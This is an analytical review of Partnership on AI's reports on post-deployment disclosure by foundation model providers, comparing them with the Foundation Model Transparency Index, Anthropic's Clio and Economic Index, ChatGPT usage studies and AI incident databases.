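# Partnership on AI's "Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models": Reporting on AI Use and Harm After Release

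## What the report is and what it asks developers to disclose

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, examines what AI developers make public about their foundation models once people have started using them. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the report in early 2025 and plans further progress reports of the same kind. Neither the report nor its web page gives an exact publication date, but Pratt and Tanjaya cite web traffic for January 2025 and treat the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the latest one.

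Pratt and Tanjaya ask providers, the organisations that develop and release foundation models, to publish aggregate data on how people use the models, support research into the models' effects on society, report incidents and policy violations, and share user feedback. They divide these four practices into 18 processes, and rate 17 of them by how many of 12 providers carried out each one in November 2024.

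### Who stands behind it

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016, according to its timeline. The partners listed in *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) now extend well beyond the technology industry and include the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, JPMorganChase and UNICEF. PAI puts the total at more than 140 organisations in 17 countries. Its revenue was about $9.0 million in 2024, according to its *Form 990* (2026), the tax return that American non-profits file. PAI reports that 53% of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy.

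Half of the developers that Partnership on AI (PAI) rated are also its partners. The Allen Institute for AI, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear on the 2025 partner list, and for-profit partners make a contribution every year. Staff from all of them except OpenAI were also in the working group that helped shape the report. According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, corporate partners give general support that they do not earmark for a project, companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats, and directors do not decide what a project finds or recommends. These rules guard against a donor dictating a result, but they cannot rule out a milder influence on which disclosures seem reasonable to ask for, since some of the people PAI consulted work for firms that would have to make those disclosures. Still, the ratings were hardly flattering to the donors, since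 11 of the 17 were "low" or "none".

### The gap between release and use

Developers usually publish a model card or system card when they release a model, covering such things as its training data, test results, known limitations and permitted uses. Pratt and Tanjaya accept that this documentation is well established, but object that most of it describes the model before the public has used it. Lawmakers have largely followed the same pattern by requiring risk assessments and evaluations before release. A model card can include the share of medical exam questions that a model answered wrongly, but not the number of people who later asked the model about their own symptoms, or what happened to them.

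Pratt and Tanjaya use "post-deployment impacts" to mean the effects a model has on people, the economy or the environment once it is in use. They contrast the lack of information about these impacts with how widely models are used, noting that pages related to ChatGPT drew more than three billion views in January 2025, which made its site the 13th most viewed on the internet.

Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some outside support for the complaint in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They examined 186 release reports from developers and 183 sources of post-release evaluations, and describe the assessment of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices as uneven across the field. Because they studied evaluations rather than usage data, their work supports the general point about social impact more than the specific one about use.

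### Where the request comes from

PAI had already asked for much of this. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first released in 2023, is a website on which a provider selects how capable its model is and how it plans to release it, and then receives a matching set of recommendations. PAI sorts these into "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices, which go further. For the most capable models under restricted access, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) includes a call for "periodic transparency reports following established standards, disclosing aggregated usage insights and violation data". The 2025 report grew mainly out of that sentence. Pratt and Tanjaya take over five other guidelines with it:

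- assess the real-world impact of models, for example with outside researchers;
- contribute anonymised data to shared efforts to track incidents;
- monitor and report the environmental impacts of developing and running models;
- be open about how monitoring works, while protecting users' privacy;
- work with academics, civil society and worker organisations on measuring, disclosing and reducing severe risks to the labour market.

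Of the six, only environmental reporting is a baseline practice in that checklist, so a provider could meet PAI's minimum without publishing any usage figures. The 2025 report is stricter in effect because it measures the whole field against practices that PAI had mostly treated as optional until then.

PAI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, the other forerunner, compares the documentation requirements of eight policy frameworks for foundation models. It highlights calls for monitoring and documentation after release, and Pratt and Tanjaya add that little action had followed.

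### Who can see how people use a model

Information about use is spread across a chain of organisations. A hypothetical medical chatbot, built from examples in the open-model checklist of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, illustrates this. Nvidia supplies hardware and Common Crawl supplies text. Meta trains a Llama model, Hugging Face offers it for download, and the makers of Meditron adapt it to medicine. A software firm builds an app with the adapted model, Apple's App Store distributes the app, and a patient types in a question. The hardware and cloud companies know how much energy was used, the software firm may hold the conversation, and only the patient knows whether the answer helped. Pratt and Tanjaya focus on the provider, here Meta, because providers make the main decisions about a model's development and release and are well placed to gather information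 from the others.

How much information a provider can gather depends on how the model is released. People can use a restricted access model only through a service run by its provider or a host, and that service can log each prompt. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-4 through an API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to the model, so OpenAI can observe this use and make changes as soon as problems are reported.

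Anyone can download the weights of an open model, which are the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Meta released Llama 3 this way. People can then run it on their own computers or retrain it for a new purpose, and Meta receives no record of their conversations. Pratt and Tanjaya consider it technically infeasible at present for open providers to monitor usage logs. Developers also cannot recall weights they have released, and Partnership on AI notes that they cannot shut down the systems that others build with them.

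In practice, how much usage data can be disclosed depends more on who runs the model, and under what contract, than on whether it is labeled "open" or "restricted". Many people use open models through cloud companies, which can measure that use. Meta drew on such measurements when it announced that use of Llama across its major cloud partners, counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), had more than doubled between May and July 2024. That figure shows growth, but not who used Llama or for what. Providers of restricted models may have made privacy commitments to business customers that stop them from sharing how those customers use the model.

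### The four practices and their 18 processes

The table lists each process with a hypothetical example of what a developer would publish under it. Several of the examples are based on real cases that Pratt and Tanjaya collected.

| Process | What a developer would publish |
|---|---|
| **Practice 1: usage** | |
| 1.1 Conduct surveys or user research on downstream use | Survey results on how many adults use the model, and for what |
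| 1.2 Create tools for sharing activity logs with trusted third parties | A system in which approved researchers analyse chat logs without receiving a copy |
| 1.3 Implement and track watermarks or identifiers | Figures on where images with the model's hidden mark turn up |
| 1.4 Report aggregate usage statistics | Shares of conversations by country, sector and task, with high-risk uses such as medicine listed separately |
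| 1.5 Share information on downstream applications | A list, by industry, of products that run on the model |
| **Practice 2: societal impact research** | |
| 2.1 Report on labour impact indicators | The tasks in each occupation for which workers use the model, and the pay of data annotators |
| 2.2 Report on environmental impact indicators | Energy, water and carbon totals, with the location of data centres |
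| 2.3 Report on synthetic content indicators | The number of times users opened a label marking a picture as AI-made |
| 2.4 Disclose third-party research access | The terms on which outside researchers can study the model |
| 2.5 Disclose resources and funding for impact research | A grant budget for studies of economic and social effects |
| **Practice 3: incidents and policy violations** | |
| 3.1 Monitor for incidents | An account of how staff detect and investigate harmful failures |
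| 3.2 Monitor for policy violations | A description of the software that flags forbidden uses |
| 3.3 Share summaries of internal reports | Quarterly counts of violations by type, with the action taken |
| 3.4 Systematically report incidents to a third party | A record of incidents sent to an outside database, graded by severity |
| **Practice 4: user feedback** | |
| 4.1 Disclose the feedback mechanism | A page explaining how users and app developers can report a bad answer |
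| 4.2 Aggregate feedback into summaries | The most common complaints of the past quarter |
| 4.3 Disclose the follow-up or redress process | The steps that follow a complaint, and how long they take |
| 4.4 Create incentives to give feedback | The terms of a reward scheme for people who find faults |

Usage comes first because the second practice depends on it. Pratt and Tanjaya call aggregate usage data, meaning counts and shares that do not expose individual conversations, a prerequisite for research on societal impact. For example, an economist studying how a model affects paralegals' work needs to know roughly how many paralegals use it and for which tasks. The best early example they found was Anthropic's Clio, an automated tool that analyses conversations in aggregate while protecting privacy. They leave only Process 1.1 unrated, because providers may not play a key part in it. Ofcom,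 the British communications regulator, has for instance published its own statistics on ChatGPT use.

The report is more cautious about effects on society. It acknowledges that tracing a change in employment or emissions to one particular model may be impossible, so it asks for indicators, which are measurable quantities that might reveal a pattern over time. Some of these could take years to show anything. This more modest request is sensible, but a provider could carry out processes 2.1 to 2.3 in full and still not establish how much of any change its model had caused.

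The third practice covers both incidents and policy violations, which overlap only in part. Pratt and Tanjaya follow the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in defining an incident as an event in which the use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. A policy violation is use that breaks the provider's own rules. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose may come to harm without breaking any rule, while someone who asks for help writing a computer virus and is refused has broken the rules without causing harm. A provider that counts only violations will miss the first case. Pratt and Tanjaya cite as precedents Google's transparency reports and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, a public catalogue of security flaws in software.

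Developers often already have the data they need to report on user feedback. Meta has a form for submitting a Llama prompt and the model's reply if the content is hateful or concerns something like illegal weapons. Microsoft pays between $2,000 and $15,000 for qualifying reports of vulnerabilities in its Copilot assistant. Such rewards attract security researchers but offer little to an ordinary user who received a misleading or insulting reply.

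About eight of the 18 processes (1.1, 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 to 2.3, 3.3 and 4.2) would give the public findings about use, effects or complaints. The other ten concern how developers gather such information, through tools, monitoring, research access, funding, feedback forms and channels to third parties. A developer could carry out all ten and tell readers that it monitors for abuse without disclosing how much it has found. Pratt and Tanjaya do not present the list as complete. They leave out the disclosure of model updates and of plans for retiring old models, partly to keep the work manageable.

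### The benefits claimed, and a qualification

Pratt and Tanjaya expect four benefits from these disclosures. First, society would benefit more widely, because published information helps people recognise valuable uses and may increase their trust in the systems. Second, disclosure would improve risk management, because judging how likely and how severe a risk is requires evidence of what models do in the world. Third, policymakers would have the data they need to keep rules in proportion to the problem, which matters because regulation costs money to write, follow and enforce. Fourth, early disclosures would give the industry something to compare, even if their formats differ, and common standards could develop from there.

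The report argues for these four claims but doesn't measure any of them. The claim about policy is the most convincing because it links a specific number to a decision. If a provider published the share of prompts that lead to nonconsensual sexual images of real people, legislators could fit a rule to the size of the problem. The claim about trust is weaker because honest figures on harm might well lower trust in a particular model, sometimes rightly.

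*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* also accepts that some information should be withheld from the public or released later. A full report on a flaw that exposes users' data could violate those users' privacy, so a provider might publish a redacted version and give the details only to trusted parties. That is reasonable, but much then depends on who decides what is too sensitive to publish. PAI has since become more worried about this. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private channels, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible.

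## How much developers disclose, judged from public documents

Pratt and Tanjaya checked what 12 providers had made public by November 2024. Seven release open models: the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo), BigCode (StarCoder), IBM (Granite), Meta (Llama 3.1), Microsoft (Phi-3), Mistral (Mistral Small) and Stability AI (Stable Diffusion 3). The other five offer restricted-access models: Anthropic (Claude 3.5), Cohere (Command), Google (Gemini 1.5), Inflection (Inflection 2.5) and OpenAI (GPT-4).

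Pratt and Tanjaya searched public documents for evidence that each provider carried out each process, or was working with others to do so. They then asked every provider to confirm the facts and add anything missing. Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not respond. Finally, they counted the providers that had adopted each process and converted the count into a level of adoption. The table gives the scale and the results for the 17 rated processes.

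| Level of adoption | Providers out of 12 | Processes at this level |
|---|---|---|
| None (3 processes) | 0 | 1.2 tools for sharing activity logs; 1.3 watermarks or identifiers; 3.4 incident reports to a third party |
| Low (8) | 1–3, or any partial adoption | 1.4 aggregate usage statistics; 1.5 downstream applications; 2.1 labour indicators; 2.2 environmental indicators; 2.3 synthetic content indicators; 3.3 summaries of incidents and violations; 4.3 follow-up and redress; 4.4 incentives for feedback |
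| Medium (4) | 4–6 | 2.4 third-party research access; 3.1 monitoring for incidents; 3.2 monitoring for policy violations; 4.2 feedback summaries |
| High (2) | 7–12 | 2.5 resources and funding for impact research; 4.1 feedback mechanism |

Providers did poorly on the processes that would give the public information about use or harm. Six of these seven processes are rated "low". The exception is feedback summaries, whose "medium" rating is doubtful. The two processes rated "high", committing resources and giving users a channel for complaints, don't themselves give the public this information. Pratt and Tanjaya conclude that providers collect information on impacts but seldom release it. They found significant progress only where a provider had a business reason to act, such as gathering feedback to train its models.

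### From evidence to rating: aggregate usage statistics

Under Process 1.4, providers should report how use of their models breaks down by country, sector or task. Four of the 12 had already said that they did not share such data. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI stated this in their May 2024 disclosures to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI companies. Stability AI added that it might release figures for its video site after reaching certain milestones.

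Pratt and Tanjaya cite several examples of disclosure, including Anthropic's analysis of one million conversations by language and use case, Meta's announcement that Llama traffic had more than doubled, and the download counts that the hosting site Hugging Face displays for OLMo and Llama. Only Anthropic's analysis breaks use down in the way the process requires. Pratt and Tanjaya treat a total without use cases or countries as a partial implementation. They rate the process "low" because they found only one provider with a breakdown and a few partial cases.

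The evidence from Anthropic appears to postdate the ratings, which are dated November 2024. Anthropic released Clio, the tool behind the analysis, in December 2024 and the first edition of its Economic Index, a study of the tasks people use Claude for, in February 2025. Elsewhere Pratt and Tanjaya kept to the November date, noting for instance that Anthropic had published no summaries of its safeguards reports "as of November 2024". Process 1.4 would stay "low" without Anthropic, because Meta's partial figure is enough. But the same rule makes the rating uninformative, because the level would still be "low" if all 12 providers published a bare total and nothing else.

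### Weak points in the ratings

A single borderline judgement can change a process's adoption level. For environmental reporting (2.2), Pratt and Tanjaya found that BigCode, IBM and Meta had disclosed compute, energy use and carbon emissions. Stability AI had disclosed energy and carbon, and Microsoft only compute. The level was "low" because there were three full adopters, but it would have been "medium" if Stability AI's two figures out of three had counted as adoption. The figures came from disclosures to the transparency index, whose environmental questions were about building a model, so they provide little information about the electricity or water a model uses after its release, the stage that the PAI report is about.

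The ratings also don't measure quality, which matters most for the "high" on resources and funding (2.5). Nine of the 12 providers had signed voluntary commitments that the White House collected in 2023. Pratt and Tanjaya name eight of the nine and list little evidence beyond those signatures. A signature doesn't show that a provider set aside money or finished a study. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a check on another of those commitments, to protect model weights from theft, which found that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

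The evidence for feedback summaries (4.2) is an IBM feedback portal, an OpenAI developer forum, Cohere's Discord channel, and Hugging Face discussion pages for models from Microsoft, BigCode, Mistral and Stability AI. Readers can find individual complaints there but would have to summarise them themselves. Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledge elsewhere that providers do not typically publish such summaries, which seems inconsistent with a "medium" rating. The list covers seven providers, which would have been enough for "high" if all of them had counted.

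Pratt and Tanjaya were much stricter about watermarks (1.3) than about feedback. They rated adoption of the watermarking process "none", even though Google had developed SynthID, which embeds hidden marks in AI-generated images, audio, text and video. This may be because the process requires a provider to track its marks as well as insert them. If they had been equally strict about feedback, its rating would have been lower too.

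Pratt and Tanjaya assessed monitoring for incidents and for policy violations together, because they thought what companies call abuse monitoring could cover both. They rated both "medium", though most of the evidence concerns violations. Google, for example, detects abuse with automated classifiers, which would probably miss harm that breaks no rule. The "low" rating for sharing summaries of incidents (3.3) is also based on little evidence. The provider examples are Anthropic's unfulfilled promise and OpenAI's log of outages and performance problems, few of which would count as incidents under the OECD definition that the report adopts.

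Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledge five limitations and offer a remedy for each:

- Some processes depend on organisations other than the provider, so they left one process unrated.
- They did not score quality, so they wrote notes on the examples.
- Open and restricted access models need different practices, so they flagged the processes that are hard for open providers.
- Twelve providers are not the whole field, so they chose models with varying degrees of openness.
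- A yes-or-no judgement loses detail, so they used four levels for the field as a whole.

The notes are the most useful of these remedies because they let a reader see that a "high" rating is based on signatures. The four levels help less because they only group the same yes-or-no judgements. The choice of providers also limits some ratings, which Pratt and Tanjaya do not discuss. Seven of the 12 providers are open, so any process that only restricted providers can carry out has at most five adopters and cannot be rated above "medium".

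The review process may have made the ratings less independent. The working group that reviewed the draft included staff from five of the rated organisations, and PAI accepted the vast majority of the comments it received. Companies have much more reason to point out disclosures that PAI missed than ones it credited too generously. PAI published levels for the field and no company scores, which reduces the risk of bias because one generous judgement would do little for a company's reputation.

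Most of these faults make the ratings too high. The treatment of SynthID may be an exception, and so may the ratings of the four providers that did not respond, because nobody supplied their missing evidence. Correcting the generous ratings would show even less disclosure, so the main finding that developers disclose little looks more reliable than several of the individual ratings.

### The 2026 follow-up

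PAI published its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* on 29 April 2026, according to its *Resource Library*. Pratt and Tanjaya wrote this report too, drawing on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. In *Report on foundation model impacts released*, Smith (2026) lists the 13 providers and counts 19 processes, one more than before. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek are new to the list, and BigCode and Inflection are no longer on it.

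This time Partnership on AI rated progress between 2025 and 2026, and it separated "practice leaders" from the other providers.

| Practice | Progress by practice leaders | Progress by the rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Usage | Significant | Limited or moderate (PAI gives both) |
| 2. Societal impact research | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3. Incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
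| 4. User feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

PAI's web page presents these results twice, and the two versions differ on how much progress the rest of the field has made on usage. One version calls that progress "limited", which fits better with PAI's overall finding that most providers often lag behind the leaders, but the page does not make clear which version is correct.

Progress also differs from the level of adoption, which the first report measured. A provider that went from publishing nothing in 2024 to publishing a little in 2026 can show more progress than one that published a great deal in both years. The change of providers also complicates the comparison. BigCode had been one of only three providers with full environmental figures, and two of the newcomers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored zero for usage data in the transparency index. Some of the gap between the leaders and the rest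 may therefore reflect the change in providers.

The most encouraging of PAI's seven insights is that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising privacy, and that the results can inform public policy. Since such reporting is possible, the remaining question is why so few providers do it. Providers have begun to warn of risks to entry-level staff and of changing skill requirements, but they have not published research on the abuse of workers or on how they source labour, where the findings might reflect badly on them.

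Providers report environmental impacts in such different ways that PAI considers standards crucial. They report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate with AI, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Some voluntarily disclose security incidents, which speeds up threat detection, but they often overlook broader harms to users and society. They also prioritize security risks over wider safety concerns when they ask for feedback.

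The seventh insight is that providers of open models have serious difficulty applying the scientific and policy guidance on impact reporting, so they report less. Overall, Partnership on AI finds that the public has more information than ever about AI use and possible effects on jobs, but it is still unknown how common harms and serious incidents are.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

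The index, which began in 2023, offers an outside check on PAI's work. Its topics range from training data to whistleblower policies. For the third edition, Wan and colleagues set 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens downstream. They scored 13 companies, each on one leading model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest the results.

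The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies scored especially low on the subjects closest to PAI's concerns. They averaged 25% on the five usage data indicators and 29% on the seven impact indicators, which cover topics such as which products use a model and how many people use those products. Six companies, including Google and Meta, earned no points for usage data. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its leading model.

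Even a company with a perfect score for usage data may publish very few usage figures. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, received 100% and IBM received 80%, yet Wan and colleagues note that both lack information about how their customers use the models. Under the 2025 rules, which reasonably reward candour, a company can earn a point by admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming who holds it. Anthropic scored only 60%, although Wan and colleagues call it a leader in usage transparency and PAI treats it as the example to follow.

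When companies responded to their first scores in the index, the average rose by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Many of those gains may have been fair corrections, but they show how much a company's participation can affect its score. For the six companies without reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI search agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found extra information for 13 of the 100 indicators per company, much of it about downstream matters, and missed information that the researchers had found for eight. PAI's search of public documents probably missed some disclosures too, particularly from the four providers that never replied.

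### Why one finds progress and the other decline

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Partnership on AI (PAI) examines only what providers disclose about their models' impacts, whereas most of the index's points concern other matters. A company that publishes more about usage and less about training data can therefore improve on one measure and fall on the other. The index also averages scores across all its companies, while PAI's strongest result, "significant" progress on usage, applies only to the leaders. Finally, PAI's comparison runs into 2026, but the index scored models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025.

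The fall in the index is hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged from 2024, wrote 55 new ones, and revised, split or merged others to make the remaining 36. They deliberately made several stricter. For example, a vague description of a model's capabilities once earned a point, but a company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. They also added low-scoring companies such as xAI. Companies scored in both years lost points too, from two for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, so the newcomers don't explain the whole fall. But those losses still combine the effects of stricter indicators and reduced disclosure. The clearest case of withdrawn disclosure is AI21 Labs, which reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

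Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, also reports that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. This trend matches the transparency index so closely that the survey is probably repeating the index's result, so it should not count as a second measurement.

PAI and the index are not fully independent either. Pratt and Tanjaya used companies' 2024 submissions to the index as evidence on usage statistics and environmental reporting. Some of that information was public only because the index team had asked for it. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in response that year. In 2025, participation fell from 14 companies to seven. Microsoft declined to take part and Stability AI did not reply, so neither provided a new submission like the ones PAI had relied on.

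Goswami and colleagues provide better evidence that some disclosure really has shrunk, because they compared developers' release reports with later evaluations and did not depend on the index's changing questions. In the 186 release reports they studied, reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over time. The 183 later sources covered bias, harmful content and performance differences between groups more broadly and rigorously.

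Outside researchers can make up for only part of what developers leave out. They can test a model for bias, but only its developer can report authoritatively on the origin of the training data, the work of content moderators or the financial cost. Some companies now publish the environmental footprint of an average prompt, but as Wan and colleagues point out, most do not reveal total usage, so outsiders cannot estimate the total footprint. Developers interviewed by Goswami and colleagues indicated that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help a product win customers or a regulation requires them.

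## What data from deployed systems reveal about use and harm

A provider that wants to report how people use its model has to summarize millions of private conversations in a few figures without exposing anyone. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) name four obstacles in *Clio*: the conversations contain sensitive personal and business information, reading them can distress staff, there are far too many for people to read, and competitors could learn about a company's customers from the results. Anthropic's Clio addresses the first three by having AI models read the conversations. Software cannot resolve the fourth, which is a matter of incentives.

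### From private conversations to published categories

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her new blood pressure tablets could be making her dizzy. Clio would handle this hypothetical conversation in six steps:

1. A model writes a short description of the request, such as "explain the side effects of a medicine", under an instruction to omit private details. Clio also records other attributes, such as the language.
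2. Software turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then groups nearby descriptions into clusters.
3. Clio deletes any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
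5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that could still identify a person or a small group, such as a business with 15 staff.
6. Clio arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.

An analyst would learn what share of conversations concerned the side effects of medicines, but would never see the woman's question.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, it produced no clusters containing private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so computing costs hardly explain why other providers publish so little. The privacy protection is less certain. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a local copy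 of Clio to leak details from synthetic medical chats, and they argue that such systems need formal privacy guarantees.

Deleting small clusters protects individuals but also hides rare events. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent. For its own safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the size thresholds and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts, so Anthropic has a more revealing view of misuse than the one it normally publishes. This version exposed a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Clio also revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's other safeguards, which flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role play on sensitive themes and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs.

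### What the Economic Index measured

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Clio for the first edition of Anthropic's Economic Index. They took one million conversations on free and Pro accounts from December 2024 and January 2025 and matched each to a task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations. O\*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for a model to compare at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree and Claude worked down from a broad branch to the closest task.

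Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, and those from arts, design and media for 10.3%. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the listed tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three quarters in only about 4%. In physical therapy, for example, people used Claude for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment. Handa and colleagues classed 57% of use as augmentation, where a person learns from Claude or works through a task with it, and 43% as automation, where Claude does the task with little involvement from the person.

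Handa and colleagues counted a task once it appeared in 15 conversations from five accounts. They did not know the users' jobs, so someone planning their own meals could add to the total for dietitians. The 36% figure therefore does not mean that a third of workers use AI. The researchers also could not see what people did with Claude's answers.

The June edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions and sought more emotional support. Explanations were the most common product of a conversation, at 17%, ahead of documents and reports at 15%. Use remains geographically concentrated. PPC Land reports that the top 20 countries by use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45%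 the previous November.

The June edition also comes closer to measuring effects on work. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions and found that the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. But these answers provide little evidence of what has happened to jobs, because they are the expectations of regular users, roughly 30% of whom worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

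### What people do with ChatGPT

OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues in September 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* calls it the largest study of consumer use up to that time. The researchers randomly sampled 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and WBUR (2025) reports that 73% were unrelated to work. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at about 29% of use, including tutoring, at roughly 10% of messages. The share of messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24%.

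Like Anthropic, OpenAI had software classify the messages. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that the study excluded business, education and API traffic, people under 18, banned or deleted accounts, logged-out users and those who had opted out of training. These exclusions protect privacy, but they also mean that the 73% applies only to consumer accounts. Because the study omits minors and banned users, it cannot show how often ChatGPT harms children or how often people abuse it.

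Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice now leads OpenAI's newer figures, from October 2026, with 28.1% of requests, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that about one in five consumer messages are requests for information, a smaller increase than in earlier data. Outsiders cannot tell from the headline shares alone whether the changes come from what people ask or from how OpenAI sorts it.

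Computer and mathematical tasks make up roughly 30% of use on Claude, so Anthropic's figures alone would give a misleading picture of AI use as a whole. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) makes a similar point about research on jobs, where estimates of an occupation's exposure to AI depend partly on which workers chose the platform that supplied the data. Companies also classify use differently. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains that Anthropic reports on individual O\*NET tasks, Microsoft sorted about 200,000 Copilot conversations into broader work activities, and OpenAI reported at a still broader level and added 24 categories of its own.

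Google, which scored zero for usage data in the 2025 transparency index, has begun similar work. Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Google launches global study of millions of AI chats* that the company started ATLAS, a study of how people use its AI products, in July.

### Conversations collected by outsiders

Researchers can avoid relying on providers by asking users for their conversations. The best-known collection of these is WildChat. According to *Trust No Bot* (2024), WildChat's creators offered free access to a chatbot running on OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their data. The original release contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on a larger release that runs to July 2025.

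WildChat's great advantage is that anyone can read its conversations. *Trust No Bot* examines the personal details people reveal to chatbots, details that Clio is designed to remove. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* analyses a random sample of 100,000 English conversations for failures in the exchanges.

WildChat's weakness is selection bias. People who give up their privacy for free access may have unusual reasons for doing so, and are probably less likely to ask about a medical or legal problem. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat. They also estimated that coding made up 15–25% of conversations in each dataset they compared, including WildChat, which is several times the share in OpenAI's latest figures. The periods and definitions differ, but the gap is large enough to make WildChat a poor guide to ordinary ChatGPT use.

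Newer projects have tried to broaden the evidence. According to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the AI Observatory combines seven datasets, with 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users and 52 models. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, drawn from an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States. Health was the most common of its 28 subjects, accounting for one in ten conversations. OpenAI's main categories do not show how common health questions are, because such questions could fall under either practical advice or information seeking.

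Even complete logs would not show what happens to users after a conversation ends. To learn that, researchers have to follow the users themselves. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which heavy use correlated with more loneliness. The correlation does not establish whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used ChatGPT more.

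### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Public evidence of harm comes mostly from two collections of incidents. Editors at the AI Incident Database review submissions of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD's monitor automatically searches news in many languages and finds far more incidents, with a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month.

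Both collections favour events that attract attention. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. It would readily capture the antisemitic posts that xAI's Grok produced on X in July 2025, but would probably miss a patient who privately followed bad advice about a drug dose. Incident reports also don't always identify a particular foundation model. When scammers cloned the website of the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics, security experts said that AI made such fraud easier, but that does not identify the provider responsible.

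The rise in the database count from 233 to 362 incidents could reflect more dangerous systems, more use or more reporting. Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator, such as the number of conversations or organisations in which an incident could have occurred. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations while the share of organisations affected stayed the same, which the database count could not have shown.

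An illustrative calculation shows how much the denominator matters. ChatGPT users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU. Assume ten messages per conversation, which gives 250 million conversations a day, and assume that one in 100,000 contains a harmful exchange:

- There would be 2,500 harmful exchanges a day, or about 912,500 a year.
- If one in 10,000 of these reached an incident database, it would gain about 91 entries a year. Doubling press attention would double the entries without any change in ChatGPT.
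- If use doubled and the rate of harm halved, there would still be 2,500 harmful exchanges a day, although each conversation would be half as risky.

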